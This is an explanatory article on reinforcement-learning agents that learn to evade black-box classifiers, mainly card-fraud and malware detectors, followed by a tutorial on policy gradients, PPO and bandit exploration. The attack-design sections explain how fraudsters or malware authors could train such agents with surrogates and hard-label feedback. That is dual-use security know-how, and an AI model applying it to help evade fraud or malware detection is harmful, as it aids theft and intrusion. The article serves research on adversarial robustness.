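# Reinforcement-learning attackers against black-box classifiers

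## Classifiers, attempts and feedback

In a reinforcement-learning attack on a classifier, a program learns how to get bad inputs past an automatic filter by observing which of its own inputs are accepted or rejected. The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts each new input into one of a few classes and is usually trained on past examples. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent card payments, antivirus vendors use them to detect malware, and social media companies use them to check uploaded pictures. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, dates early attacks on spam filters to 2004. Most research since then has been on image recognition, where attackers can usually practise without losing anything. Card thieves don't have this freedom, which changes what there is to learn and how much they lose while learning it.

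### Scores, thresholds and errors

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a detector that examines Windows programs before they run. Such a detector reduces each file to a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. It flags files that score above a threshold the operator sets and lets the rest through.

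For their experiments in *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built a fraud detector that combines a set of fixed rules with a trained model. A payment goes through only if both accept it. Each payment has raw features, such as its amount and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which the bank computes from past use of the card and the payment terminal.

A detector can flag something legitimate (a false positive) or pass something bad (a false negative). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Because bad inputs are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. On synthetic payments, one of the models that Lunghi and colleagues trained caught 82% of frauds, and 95% of the payments it flagged were frauds. But their test data held as many frauds as genuine payments, so these percentages imply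 that the model flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. If only one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, the same model would raise roughly fifty false alarms for each fraud it caught, which is more than any bank could accept. Anti-malware vendors have the same problem. Anderson and colleagues explain that these vendors often set the threshold conservatively to avoid flagging harmless files, which are far more common than malware, and accept that more malware gets through.

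Some bad inputs would pass even a well-chosen threshold. One reason is modelling error, where the model underestimates the danger and a better model would have caught the input. Another is drift, where conditions have changed since the training data was collected. The hardest to remove is overlap. Some frauds have the same recorded features as some honest purchases, so no model using those features can tell them apart, and any threshold that stops all such frauds also stops the honest purchases that resemble them. Statisticians call the error that remains for a perfect model the Bayes error rate. More informative features can reduce it but generally cannot eliminate it. The gaps therefore exist before anyone attacks, and an attacker has to learn where they are. In the synthetic test above, 18% of frauds got past the model although nobody had designed them to.

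### Evasion, poisoning and theft

In evasion, the attacker gets the classifier to accept an input it should flag, without changing the classifier. This happens once the model is in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker tries to reconstruct the model's parameters or design from its outputs.

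In card fraud, evasion is the most likely of these. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that a bank's training data is generally not online, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough payments to shift a model trained on a whole payment system's traffic. They don't rule this out, since a bank that retrains often may give recent payments disproportionate weight.

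### What the attacker knows, and what comes back

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. Few real attackers know this much, so the white-box case serves mainly as a worst-case test. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the answers, but not how the system produces them. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and the border between gray-box and black-box is blurry in practice. The fraudster in *FRAUD-RLA* may know the general principles of the detector, including how it computes its features, but not the trained weights. Lunghi and colleagues treat this as a black-box setting, whereas NIST lists knowledge of the features among typical gray-box assumptions.

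How much a black-box attacker learns from each attempt depends on the form of the classifier's answer. Some systems return a score, such as "malicious, 97%", and attacks on them are called score-based. Others return only the decision, known as hard-label feedback, and attacks on them are called decision-based. A score lets the attacker see whether a change helped even when the input still fails. If the score drops from 97% to 91%, the change went in a useful direction. Under hard-label feedback, a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and much less when one outcome is rare. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average answer carries about 0.08 bits, because nearly every answer is the rejection the attacker expected.

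Whether an attacker sees scores or only labels matters when comparing results, but the terminology is inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues classify attacks that use scores as "white-box", while NIST would call them black-box. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack on image classifiers, but its attacker sees the model's confidence and is rewarded for lowering it. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) attacks Android malware detectors using only the target's label, on the grounds that real attackers rarely see more. A card payment is normally a hard-label case too, because it either goes through or does not.

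### Rehearsals and attempts that count

In the standard image experiment, the attacker starts with a picture that the model classifies correctly and looks for a slightly altered version that it gets wrong. The attacker submits altered pictures one at a time and reads the model's answers. Only the final, successful picture counts as the attack. The earlier ones are queries, which carry no penalty beyond the effort of submitting them. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that an early hard-label method needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. Recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. Researchers have treated this reduction as the main measure of progress.

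How realistic is free querying? Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, think the field has been far too generous to attackers here. Unlimited access is a fair way to test a model in isolation, but a deployed model sits inside a larger system, and a burst of strange queries is itself something that a defender can notice. Debenedetti and colleagues put the complaint into a formula. If every query has a small base cost c₀, and a query that the classifier flags has an additional cost c_flagged, then

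cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all the queries and Q_flagged those that the classifier flagged. On a site that screens uploads, an innocent picture costs next to nothing, while a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. Counting only Q_total hides this. When they ran existing hard-label attacks on a standard image model, treating the class to be escaped as the flagged one, half or more of the queries drew a flag in every case. The most economical attack needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. On a site that closed an account at each flag, that would be 244 accounts for a single picture. Later work, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), extends this accounting to any ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries.

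In card fraud, the attacker cannot rehearse, because the query and the attack are the same event, as Lunghi and colleagues point out. The fraudster submits a payment and the detector judges it. If the payment passes, the fraud has succeeded and the money is gone. If it fails, the bank may block the card, leaving the fraudster with one fewer of the cards they had to steal, clone or buy.

An attacker who fails 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth try has done well in an image experiment, where the goal is to reach one success in few queries. In card fraud, the same record is a success rate of 1%, with up to 99 cards lost. The fraudster wants as many successes as possible from a limited number of attempts, counting from the first, so any attempts used to find out what works leave fewer for exploiting it.

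Malware falls somewhere in between. Queries to the target may attract attention, and McFadden and colleagues have their attacker limit them. But an attacker who finds one file that passes can send it to many machines running the same detector, so a single success can make a long search worthwhile. A fraudster, by contrast, profits only once from an accepted payment. The next payment will usually involve another card with a different history, so the fraudster needs a pattern that keeps working.

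Acceptance is a less definite result in banking than in the experiments. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues note that human investigators often review suspicious payments later, so a payment can go through and the card still be blocked. *FRAUD-RLA* leaves out this delay. Its attacker learns the result of each payment immediately, which makes learning easier than it would be against a real bank.

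### Learning from the answers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward, without anyone showing it the right action. In the card case, the agent is the fraudster's program, which makes the choices, and the environment is everything it deals with, including the detector. Before each payment, the agent gets an observation, which is whatever it knows about the card, such as its brand. The card's past use also affects the detector's decision, but the agent cannot see it. The agent then takes an action by filling in the parts of the payment it controls, including the amount. It receives a reward of 1 if the detector lets the payment through and 0 if it does not.

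The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a probability distribution over actions, so the agent may try different payments on two identical cards, and this randomness gives it new information. The learning algorithm raises the probability of actions similar to those that earned a reward and lowers the probability of actions similar to those that failed. If an accepted payment earns a reward of 1 and a rejected payment earns 0, the average reward per attempt is the share of payments accepted, so a policy that maximises expected reward also maximises the chance of acceptance.

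An episode is one complete run of the task, from a starting situation to an end. For the card fraudster it lasts a single step, in which the agent tries one payment with one card and receives one verdict. Episodes in the other experiments are longer. Domico and colleagues start each episode with an unaltered picture, let the agent change it a little at every step, using one query each time, and stop when the classifier misclassifies it or the steps run out. In *REPLICANT* the agent chooses at each step whether to modify the file further or submit it, so many steps may pass between attempts. "Step" and "attempt" mean the same thing in the card experiments but different things in the malware ones, which is easy to miss when comparing how fast two attackers learn.

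The attacker keeps its policy from one episode to the next. Most older attacks keep nothing. They search locally around one input, altering it bit by bit based on the classifier's outputs, then start over with the next. This can be efficient for a single image, but Lunghi and colleagues observe that such image attacks need about as many queries for the hundredth input as for the first.

Another approach is to train a substitute model, also called a surrogate, that imitates the target. The attacker can inspect the substitute freely, so it designs inputs that fool the substitute and then submits them to the real classifier. These inputs often fool the real classifier too, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between the classes. According to research that NIST cites, how often this happens depends on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the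 substitute is. Getting data to train the substitute is difficult. Labelled payment records are hard for an outsider to obtain, and learning from the target's answers uses up cards. Those answers are also hard to generalise from, because the detector judges each card partly by that card's history.

An attacker can also train a reinforcement-learning agent on a surrogate classifier. McFadden and colleagues did this, then used the trained policy to attack the real target. Across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, the policy's success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than that of submitting files the agent had produced that already fooled the surrogate.

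Mimicry does not use the classifier's answers. The attacker fits a statistical model to legitimate data and samples its inputs from that model, so if the detector doesn't change, the thousandth attempt should be no more likely to succeed than the first.

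## How evasion is turned into a learning problem

To attack a detector with reinforcement learning, a researcher must first decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what earns a reward and when an episode ends. These choices can make evading the same detector easy or nearly impossible to learn, and they vary widely across published attacks.

### Markov decision processes

Most of these attacks start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent makes decisions one after another. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where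 the return of an episode is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. If γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. This is reasonable for a file that an attacker modifies step by step, as long as the detector judges each submission on its own. A detector that kept a record of earlier submissions would break the assumption. Treating the entire history as the state always restores it, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, though such a state may be too large to use.

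In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent acts on an observation that contains only some of the information in the state. In the card case, the information hidden from the fraudster includes the card's payment history. A black-box classifier also hides its weights, but that does not by itself make the problem partially observable, because the weights are not part of the state. They belong to the fixed rules that turn a state and an action into a reward, and in most reinforcement-learning problems the agent does not know those rules at the start.

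### One file, one image or one payment

In the malware attack by Anderson and colleagues, an episode begins with one malicious file. At each step, the agent picks a type of modification from a set meant to preserve the program's behaviour, and the detector classifies the result. The episode ends when the file evades detection or after ten modifications. The details of each modification are random, which limits the number of available actions to a few dozen but adds noise, because the same action on the same file can produce different results.

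The agent's input is a numerical summary of the file. For convenience, Anderson and colleagues built this summary from the same features their detector used, and they expected this to produce better results than an attacker would get in practice. The detector returned only labels, but the agent's input already revealed which properties of a file the detector could take into account.

The image attack by Domico and colleagues also proceeds by small steps, but it gives the agent feedback at each one. The reward is the drop in the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A change that does not lower this probability is discarded and earns a reward of 0. Suppose one step lowers the probability from 97% to 91% and the next lowers it to 60%. The rewards are ln(0.97/0.91) ≈ 0.06 and ln(0.91/0.60) ≈ 0.42. Their sum is ln(0.97/0.60) ≈ 0.48, the same as for a single jump from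 97% to 60%, so before discounting the agent gains nothing by splitting its progress into more steps. A second version of the attack also rewards the agent for keeping the total alteration small.

FRAUD-RLA, the card attack by Lunghi and colleagues, has no sequence at all, because each episode is a single payment.

| Attack | Observation | Action | Reward | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, malware | Numerical summary of the current file | One modification of the file | Fixed positive amount if the file passes, otherwise 0 | Up to ten modifications |
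| Domico and colleagues, images | Current image, its true label and the classifier's outputs | Small changes to a few pixel values | Fall in the log-probability of the true class | Until misclassification or a step limit |
| Lunghi and colleagues, card payments | Known features of the payment | Values for all the controllable features | 1 if accepted, 0 if rejected | One payment |

Researchers can partly choose how many steps an episode has. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) treats image evasion as a series of one-step episodes. The agent proposes a complete set of changes to the original picture, reads the classifier's scores, and then starts again from the original. Unlike the other three agents, it learns from scratch on each new picture.

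### The design of FRAUD-RLA

Lunghi and colleagues represent a payment as x = (x_c, x_k, x_u). The fraudster sets the controllable features x_c, such as the amount. The fraudster can see but not change the known features x_k, which might include the card's brand, and can neither see nor change the unknown features x_u, such as the record of earlier payments.

In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) modelled real fraudsters' behaviour with experiments on industrial data and found limits to what they know about the cards they steal. Lunghi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed uninfluenced by the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. This is consistent with ignorance, but fraudsters who knew the cardholder's history and ignored it would behave the same way.

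Each round starts with the known features of a new payment. The policy maps them to a normal distribution over the controllable features, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The detector then evaluates the whole payment, including the part hidden from the agent, and returns f(x), which is 0 for accepted and 1 for blocked. The reward is 1 − f(x). The agent stores the known features, its action and the reward, and updates its policy. The next round uses a new payment, in principle with different known and unknown features. A cap on the number of rounds represents the fraudster's limited supply of cards.

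The agent learns both the centre and the spread of the distribution. Most comparable methods learn only the centre, and the researcher sets the spread by hand or shrinks it on a schedule. Lunghi and colleagues had the agent learn the spread for two reasons. The features of a payment are correlated (payments at a luxury shop's terminal tend to be larger and to use certain types of card), so the agent needs to be able to vary them together. The agent also starts with no data that could be used to choose a sensible spread.

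The unknown features affect the agent only as luck. For a given card and a given choice of controllable features, what matters is the chance of acceptance averaged over everything hidden:

q(x_k, x_c) = P(accepted | x_k, x_c).

If a kind of payment would pass with seven out of ten possible card histories, its value is 0.7. The agent cannot tell which history it has drawn, so it has to try the same kind of payment repeatedly to learn whether a rejection came from a bad choice or an unlucky card.

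FRAUD-RLA simplifies the fraudster's problem in two ways that affect how its results should be read. The agent earns a reward of 1 for any accepted payment, whatever the amount, so it maximises the number of frauds rather than the money stolen. Each round also brings a new payment, so the agent never has to account for how one payment affects the next. On a real card, the bank checks each payment against a history that includes earlier accepted payments, so a fraudster who used the same card several times would face a problem with more than one step.

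### Credit for earlier actions

Suppose a malware agent makes ten modifications to a file and the file passes after the tenth. This result doesn't show which modifications were responsible. Perhaps only the third and one other were needed, and the remaining eight did nothing. This is the credit assignment problem, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome.

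An agent with a few dozen actions cannot try every sequence, since thirty actions in sequences of ten give about 6 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. Most algorithms therefore learn a value function, which predicts the return from each state. If the predicted chance of success rises from 5% to 30% after the third modification, that modification gets most of the credit, even though the reward arrives much later. This only works if the agent can observe the modification's effect, which is one of the conditions that Anderson and colleagues expect to make learning easier. They stop at ten modifications partly to make this credit assignment easier and partly because long, repetitive sequences would leave a recognisable pattern in the file.

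A one-step episode has no earlier actions to credit and no later rewards to discount, so the return is simply the reward. This lets Krone and colleagues drop part of the usual training procedure in their image attack. For partially observable problems, researchers often use a network that remembers the earlier steps of an episode. FRAUD-RLA doesn't use one because its episodes have no earlier steps.

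The same difficulty exists on a smaller scale within a single action. The agent sets several features of a payment at once and receives only one verdict. If the payment fails, the agent can't tell whether the amount or another feature was responsible. It has to submit many varied payments before the effects of irrelevant features average out.

Gazi and colleagues explain that one-step MDPs are also called contextual bandits. The agent sees a context, picks an option and learns only how that option did, and its choice does not affect the next context. FRAUD-RLA fits this description if the hidden features are treated as random and the known features as the context. The term "contextual bandits" also refers to the algorithms made for such problems, a double use that Gazi and colleagues call confusing. When Lunghi and colleagues list contextual bandits as something to try in future, they mean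 switching to one of these algorithms while keeping the same problem.

They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which can handle long episodes, though much of what it provides for that purpose is unused in a one-step task. A contextual bandit algorithm would be a more natural fit. They chose PPO because it can handle continuous quantities, such as an amount of money, and because it usually works without much tuning. Needing little tuning is important for a fraudster because any tuning would use up cards.

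### Learning from yes or no

An attacker with full access to a classifier can use its weights to calculate how a tiny change in the input would affect the output, then choose the change that helps most. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, so policy-gradient methods differentiate the attacker's own policy instead of the classifier.

Say the policy picks action a with probability π(a), and a earns r(a) on average. The expected reward is then

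J = Σ π(a) r(a),

summed over all actions. The attacker wants to know how J changes when the policy's parameters change, which is its gradient ∇J. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a),

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself, so the agent can estimate it just by acting. After each attempt, the agent multiplies the reward it received by ∇log π(a) for the action it took, and adds a small multiple of the result to its parameters. The classifier only has to supply one number per attempt, which can be 0 or 1. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces this estimate to work by Williams in 1992.

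A textbook case with two abstract options, A and B, shows the size of the steps. The agent keeps a preference number θ for each option and chooses A with probability

π(A) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B).

After an attempt with reward R, the chosen option's preference rises by η(1 − π)R, where π is the probability it had and η is the step size. The other option's preference falls by η times its own probability times R. Suppose options A and B both start at 50%, η = 0.4, and the agent tries A and succeeds, so R = 1. The preference for A rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the preference for B falls by 0.2. The gap between them is now 0.4, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%.

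If A had failed, R would have been 0 and the probabilities would not have changed, so the agent learns only from successes. To make it learn from failures too, we can replace R with R − b, where b is a comparison level, normally an estimate of the average reward. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls this the regular form of the estimate. With b = 0.5, a failure counts as −0.5 and lowers the probability of A to about 45%, while a success counts as 0.5 and raises it to about 55% instead of 60%.

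The comparison level makes learning less erratic without changing its average direction. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. From an even start, one attempt widens the gap in A's favour by 0.12 on average, with or without the comparison level, but the comparison level reduces the variance of that change from about 0.066 to 0.026. In FRAUD-RLA, a second network, called the critic, supplies the comparison level by predicting the reward from the known features. If payments with a certain brand of card nearly always pass, the critic learns to predict this, and one more acceptance barely changes the policy.

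The same principle applies to continuous choices. Training moves the centre of the agent's distribution towards a payment's values when the payment does better than the critic predicted, or away from them when it does worse.

Mei and colleagues proved that, in the simple bandit case, this process ends up at the best option with probability 1, provided the options differ in their average reward and the step size is small enough. For rewards between 0 and 1, their argument needs a step below about 0.22, so it doesn't cover the 0.4 in the example. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee to any constant step size. Both results concern the long run, so a fraudster can't use them to predict how many cards the learning will use up. The speed depends on the problem and on where the agent starts.

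### What clipping is for

When attempts are limited, an agent can learn more from each one by updating on the same results several times, but this is risky with a plain policy gradient. In the example without a comparison level, repeating the update five times for the same accepted attempt would raise A from 50% to 80% because of one success that may have been luck. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated passes often cause "destructively large policy updates". A bad update also makes the next batch of data worse, because the agent collects it with the damaged policy.

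PPO limits how far the policy has reason to move before it collects new data. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data, and let Â be the advantage, meaning how much better the action did than expected. In a one-step task, Â is the reward minus the critic's prediction. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

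where the clip function holds ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and a successful option started at 50%, the objective stops rising once the option reaches 60%. For an option that did badly, it stops rising at 40%. A step can still overshoot these points, but nothing then pushes the policy further out. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. If the policy has moved the wrong way, towards an action that did badly, the full penalty still applies and pulls it back.

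Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, worse than random, though one task with a very low score made the average negative. Robot control is very different from card fraud, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to hold there. The reason for the limit still applies, perhaps more strongly, because failed attempts have consequences in card fraud that they don't have in a simulation.

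If the first few acceptances were flukes, clipping makes PPO shift towards them in small steps, where a plain method would make a large change. This leaves time for later results to correct the mistake, although clipping doesn't make the evidence itself any better.

### Rare successes, scores and labels

Everything so far assumes that some attempts succeed. In the malware experiments of Anderson and colleagues, training allowed 50,000 modifications in total, and between 619 and 2,444 of them (1.2% to 4.9%) led to an evasion, depending on the type of malware. The rest returned a reward of 0, a pattern researchers call sparse rewards.

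When rewards are sparse, nearly everything the agent learns comes from its rare successes. In the two-option example, suppose the average success rate is 1% and the comparison level is set to match. A failure then counts as −0.01 and lowers the chosen option's probability from 50% to 49.9%, while a success counts as 0.99 and raises it from 50% to almost 60%. The agent may wait a long time for a success, since the chance of getting none in the first hundred attempts is 37%.

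Telling good options from bad ones takes even longer. By the usual standards of statistical testing, it takes about 22 tries of each option to distinguish one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. If the rates are 2% and 1%, it takes about 2,300 tries of each, even though one option is still twice as good as the other. FRAUD-RLA mostly avoided this problem in its payment tests, where at least 12% of the first 300 attempts got through in every setting.

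Penalizing failure gives the agent more feedback, but can teach it the wrong behavior. McFadden and colleagues reward their malware agent for evading the target and penalize it for each modification and each detection. Early in training almost every submission ends in detection, so the agent can learn that the best policy is never to submit anything. To prevent this, they forced a submission at regular intervals during training and attached no reward or penalty to it. The agent could then discover a successful evasion without being penalized for the failed attempts before it.

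Scores address the shortage of rewards more directly, because the agent can be rewarded for partial progress. It can then learn from failed episodes, which teach an agent that sees only labels very little. McFadden and colleagues found that a version of their agent trained faster when rewarded for lowering the target's score. That version also submitted its sample to the target after every modification, so the scores may not explain all of the speedup.

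Domico and colleagues roughly compare score and label feedback on images, using existing attacks that involve no reinforcement learning. Square Attack, which uses scores, fooled the classifier on 29% to 61% of pictures across six combinations of model and dataset. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, fooled it on 12% to 38%, and its successful attacks took around two to three and a half times as many queries on average. Not all of the difference comes from the feedback, because the two methods also search differently. A third attack, which also uses scores, beat HopSkipJump in only five of the six cases, mostly by a smaller margin than Square Attack did.

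The advantage of using scores also depends on which model they come from. An attacker who can't get scores from the target can take them from a surrogate model, as several of the older malware attacks tested by McFadden and colleagues did. As the surrogate became less like the target, its scores predicted the target's decisions less well. McFadden and colleagues' own agent, which had learned only from a surrogate's yes-or-no verdicts, was less affected by this mismatch.

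## Exploration and exploitation when every attempt counts

A fraudster with 300 stolen cards has to decide with each card whether to repeat the kind of payment that has worked best so far (exploitation) or try another that might work better (exploration). Statisticians have studied this choice since the 1930s, at first for medical trials, where every patient given the inferior treatment is worse off. They call it the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different, unknown payout rates.

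In the basic version, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it, the learner has K options and T attempts. At each attempt it picks one option and sees the reward for that option only. When the reward is 1 or 0, each option a has a fixed success rate μ_a, which the learner does not know. If μ* is the highest of these rates, the regret after T attempts is

R_T = Tμ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] = Σ Δ_a E[n_a],

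where r_t is the reward at attempt t, n_a is the number of times the learner chose option a, and Δ_a = μ* − μ_a is the gap between that option and the best one. The second form shows that every try of a worse option costs its gap, on average. If a good option succeeds 80% of the time and a poor one 40%, a learner that spends 25 of its first 100 attempts on the poor one loses 10 successes.

After T attempts, the expected average success rate is μ* − R_T/T. This average approaches μ* if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays a fixed amount below μ* if regret grows in proportion to T. Regret compares the learner only with its best available option, so if that option succeeds 30% of the time, a learner with zero regret still fails on 70% of its attempts.

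### Two rules that keep losing

The simplest rule is pure exploitation, or the greedy rule, which always chooses the option with the best record. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give the standard example of how it fails. The learner tries each option once, and the best one fails while another succeeds. The best option now has an average of 0, and the other's average will always stay above 0 because it has one success, so the learner never returns to the best option. With success rates of 80% and 40%, this happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of runs. Each of those runs then gets, on average, 40 fewer successes per hundred attempts than it would with the best option.

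A learner that overrates an option soon finds out, because it keeps choosing that option. But if it underrates an option, it stops choosing it and so stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates a less extreme version. Three options succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the learner at first estimated each at 50%. If the worst option succeeded on its first two tries, its estimate rose above 50% and later settled near 70%, while the two better options went untried and stayed at 50%. Averaged over ten thousand runs of 1,000 attempts each, the greedy rule's loss per attempt never fell to zero.

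An obvious fix is to explore at a constant rate. Under ε-greedy, the learner picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the best record. This prevents permanent lock-in, but the random picks never stop. With ε = 10% and the same two options, half the random picks go to the poor one, so the learner loses an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 successes per attempt. That is 20 successes in the first 1,000 attempts and 200 in the first 10,000, most of them lost long after it is clear which option is better.

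The learner can reduce the waste by exploring less as it goes on. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives the best constant exploration rate for a known number of attempts, T. This rate shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), and regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3). A learner that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one option can do equally well. In 1952, Robbins proposed a rule that forces the learner to try each option at preset times, which become steadily rarer. Its average success rate approaches the best one, but the ideal spacing of those times depends on the success rates, which the learner is still trying to find out. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, concluded that the results should determine when to explore.

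### The logarithmic limit

Lai and Robbins also found how good such a rule can be. For success-or-failure rewards, their theorem states that in the long run

R_T / ln T ≥ Σ Δ_a / I(μ_a, μ*),

where the sum covers all the options that are worse than the best, and

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity I measures how much evidence one try provides, on average, that an option with success rate p does not have success rate q. With p = 40% and q = 80%, it is about 0.38. In T attempts, the learner must try the poor option about ln T / 0.38 times. That is 18 tries in 1,000 attempts, which lose about 7 successes, and 24 tries in 10,000 attempts, which lose about 10. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds only 2.4 lost successes, whereas under ε-greedy exploration the same increase multiplies the loss by ten.

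The learner has to keep exploring because an option that looks poor may actually be better than the current favourite. Over n tries, an option slightly better than the favourite has a chance of roughly e^(−nI) of producing results that bad. If this has happened, a learner that has given up on the option loses a little on nearly all of its T attempts. To stop T × e^(−nI) from growing, n has to increase in line with ln T / I.

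The theorem requires that each option's success rate stay fixed and that the learner see each result before choosing again. Combes and Proutiere (2014), in *Unimodal Bandits*, point out that it also treats the options as unrelated, so trying one gives the learner no information about the others. Finally, it applies only to rules that do well whatever the success rates are. Without this last condition, a rule that always picks the first option would beat the limit whenever that option is the best, because it would have no regret.

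The formula's "long run" can also require more attempts than any fraudster has cards for. With success rates of 2% and 1%, I is about 0.003, and for 1,000 attempts the formula gives more than 2,200 tries of the worse option. That is impossible, so the formula does not yet apply at that length. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* covers such cases with a worst-case limit. For any rule and any number of attempts T, some set of K options produces a regret on the order of √(KT), because the gaps between their success rates are too small to detect in time.

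Lai and Robbins showed that a learner can reach their limit with upper confidence bounds. An option's upper confidence bound is the highest success rate that is still plausible given its results so far. The learner mostly takes the option with the best average, but tries another when the other's bound is at least as high as that average. Many later versions simply choose the option with the highest bound. An option with few tries has a wide range of plausible rates and therefore a high bound, so the learner tries it. Further tries either show that the option is good or narrow the range and lower the bound, which limits how often the learner takes an option that is much worse than the best.

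### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, reaches the same limit by a simpler procedure. The learner chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. To do this, it draws one plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) credits two papers from 2012 and 2013 with proving that Thompson sampling attains the Lai–Robbins limit for a family of reward distributions that includes success-or-failure rewards. *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses Thompson sampling to attack malware detectors.

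When rewards are either success or failure, a learner with no information can start from a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) analyses Thompson sampling with this prior. After s successes and f failures, the belief becomes a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. Its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), and it gets narrower as results accumulate.

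Suppose option A has 3 successes and 1 failure, and option B is untried. The belief about A is a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 2, whose mean is 2/3. The belief about B is still uniform, so if the draw for A is a, the draw for B exceeds it with probability 1 − a. Averaged over the draws for A, this probability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the chance that Thompson sampling chooses B next. A greedy learner would compare the means, 2/3 and 1/2, and choose A.

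Now suppose that B fails n times while A's record stays the same. The chance that B's draw exceeds a becomes (1 − a)^(n+1), and averaging over A's distribution gives

P(choose B) = 120 / ((n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)(n + 6)).

One failure lowers the probability of trying B from 33% to 14%, and a second lowers it to 7%. After five failures it is about 1.5%, so the learner still tries B occasionally, about as often as the evidence warrants. If B had succeeded on its first try, its probability would have risen to 52%, slightly above A's. The two options would then have the same mean, but the belief about B would be wider and would more often produce a very high draw.

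Russo and colleagues use another example to show how Thompson sampling differs from random exploration. One option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Random exploration tests the second and third equally often. Thompson sampling chooses the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never, because after 1,000 tries it is very unlikely to be the best.

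The uniform prior is optimistic if successes are rare. It starts every option at 50%, and after 20 straight failures the estimate is still 4.5%. Russo and colleagues measured the effect of this optimism in a simulated website that showed visitors 100 of 1,000 items at a time, where the average item had a 2.4% chance of appealing to a visitor. Thompson sampling lost about 72 clicks over 20,000 visits with the correct prior and about 82 with the uniform one. The difference is small, but each visit could provide information about many items at once, and a single payment provides much less.

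### How many attempts remain

A learner that explores gives up some success now for information it can use later, so the value of exploring depends on how many attempts remain. The basic form of Thompson sampling does not take this into account. In the example above, it would choose B with probability 1/3 even on the last attempt, when it could no longer use anything it learned.

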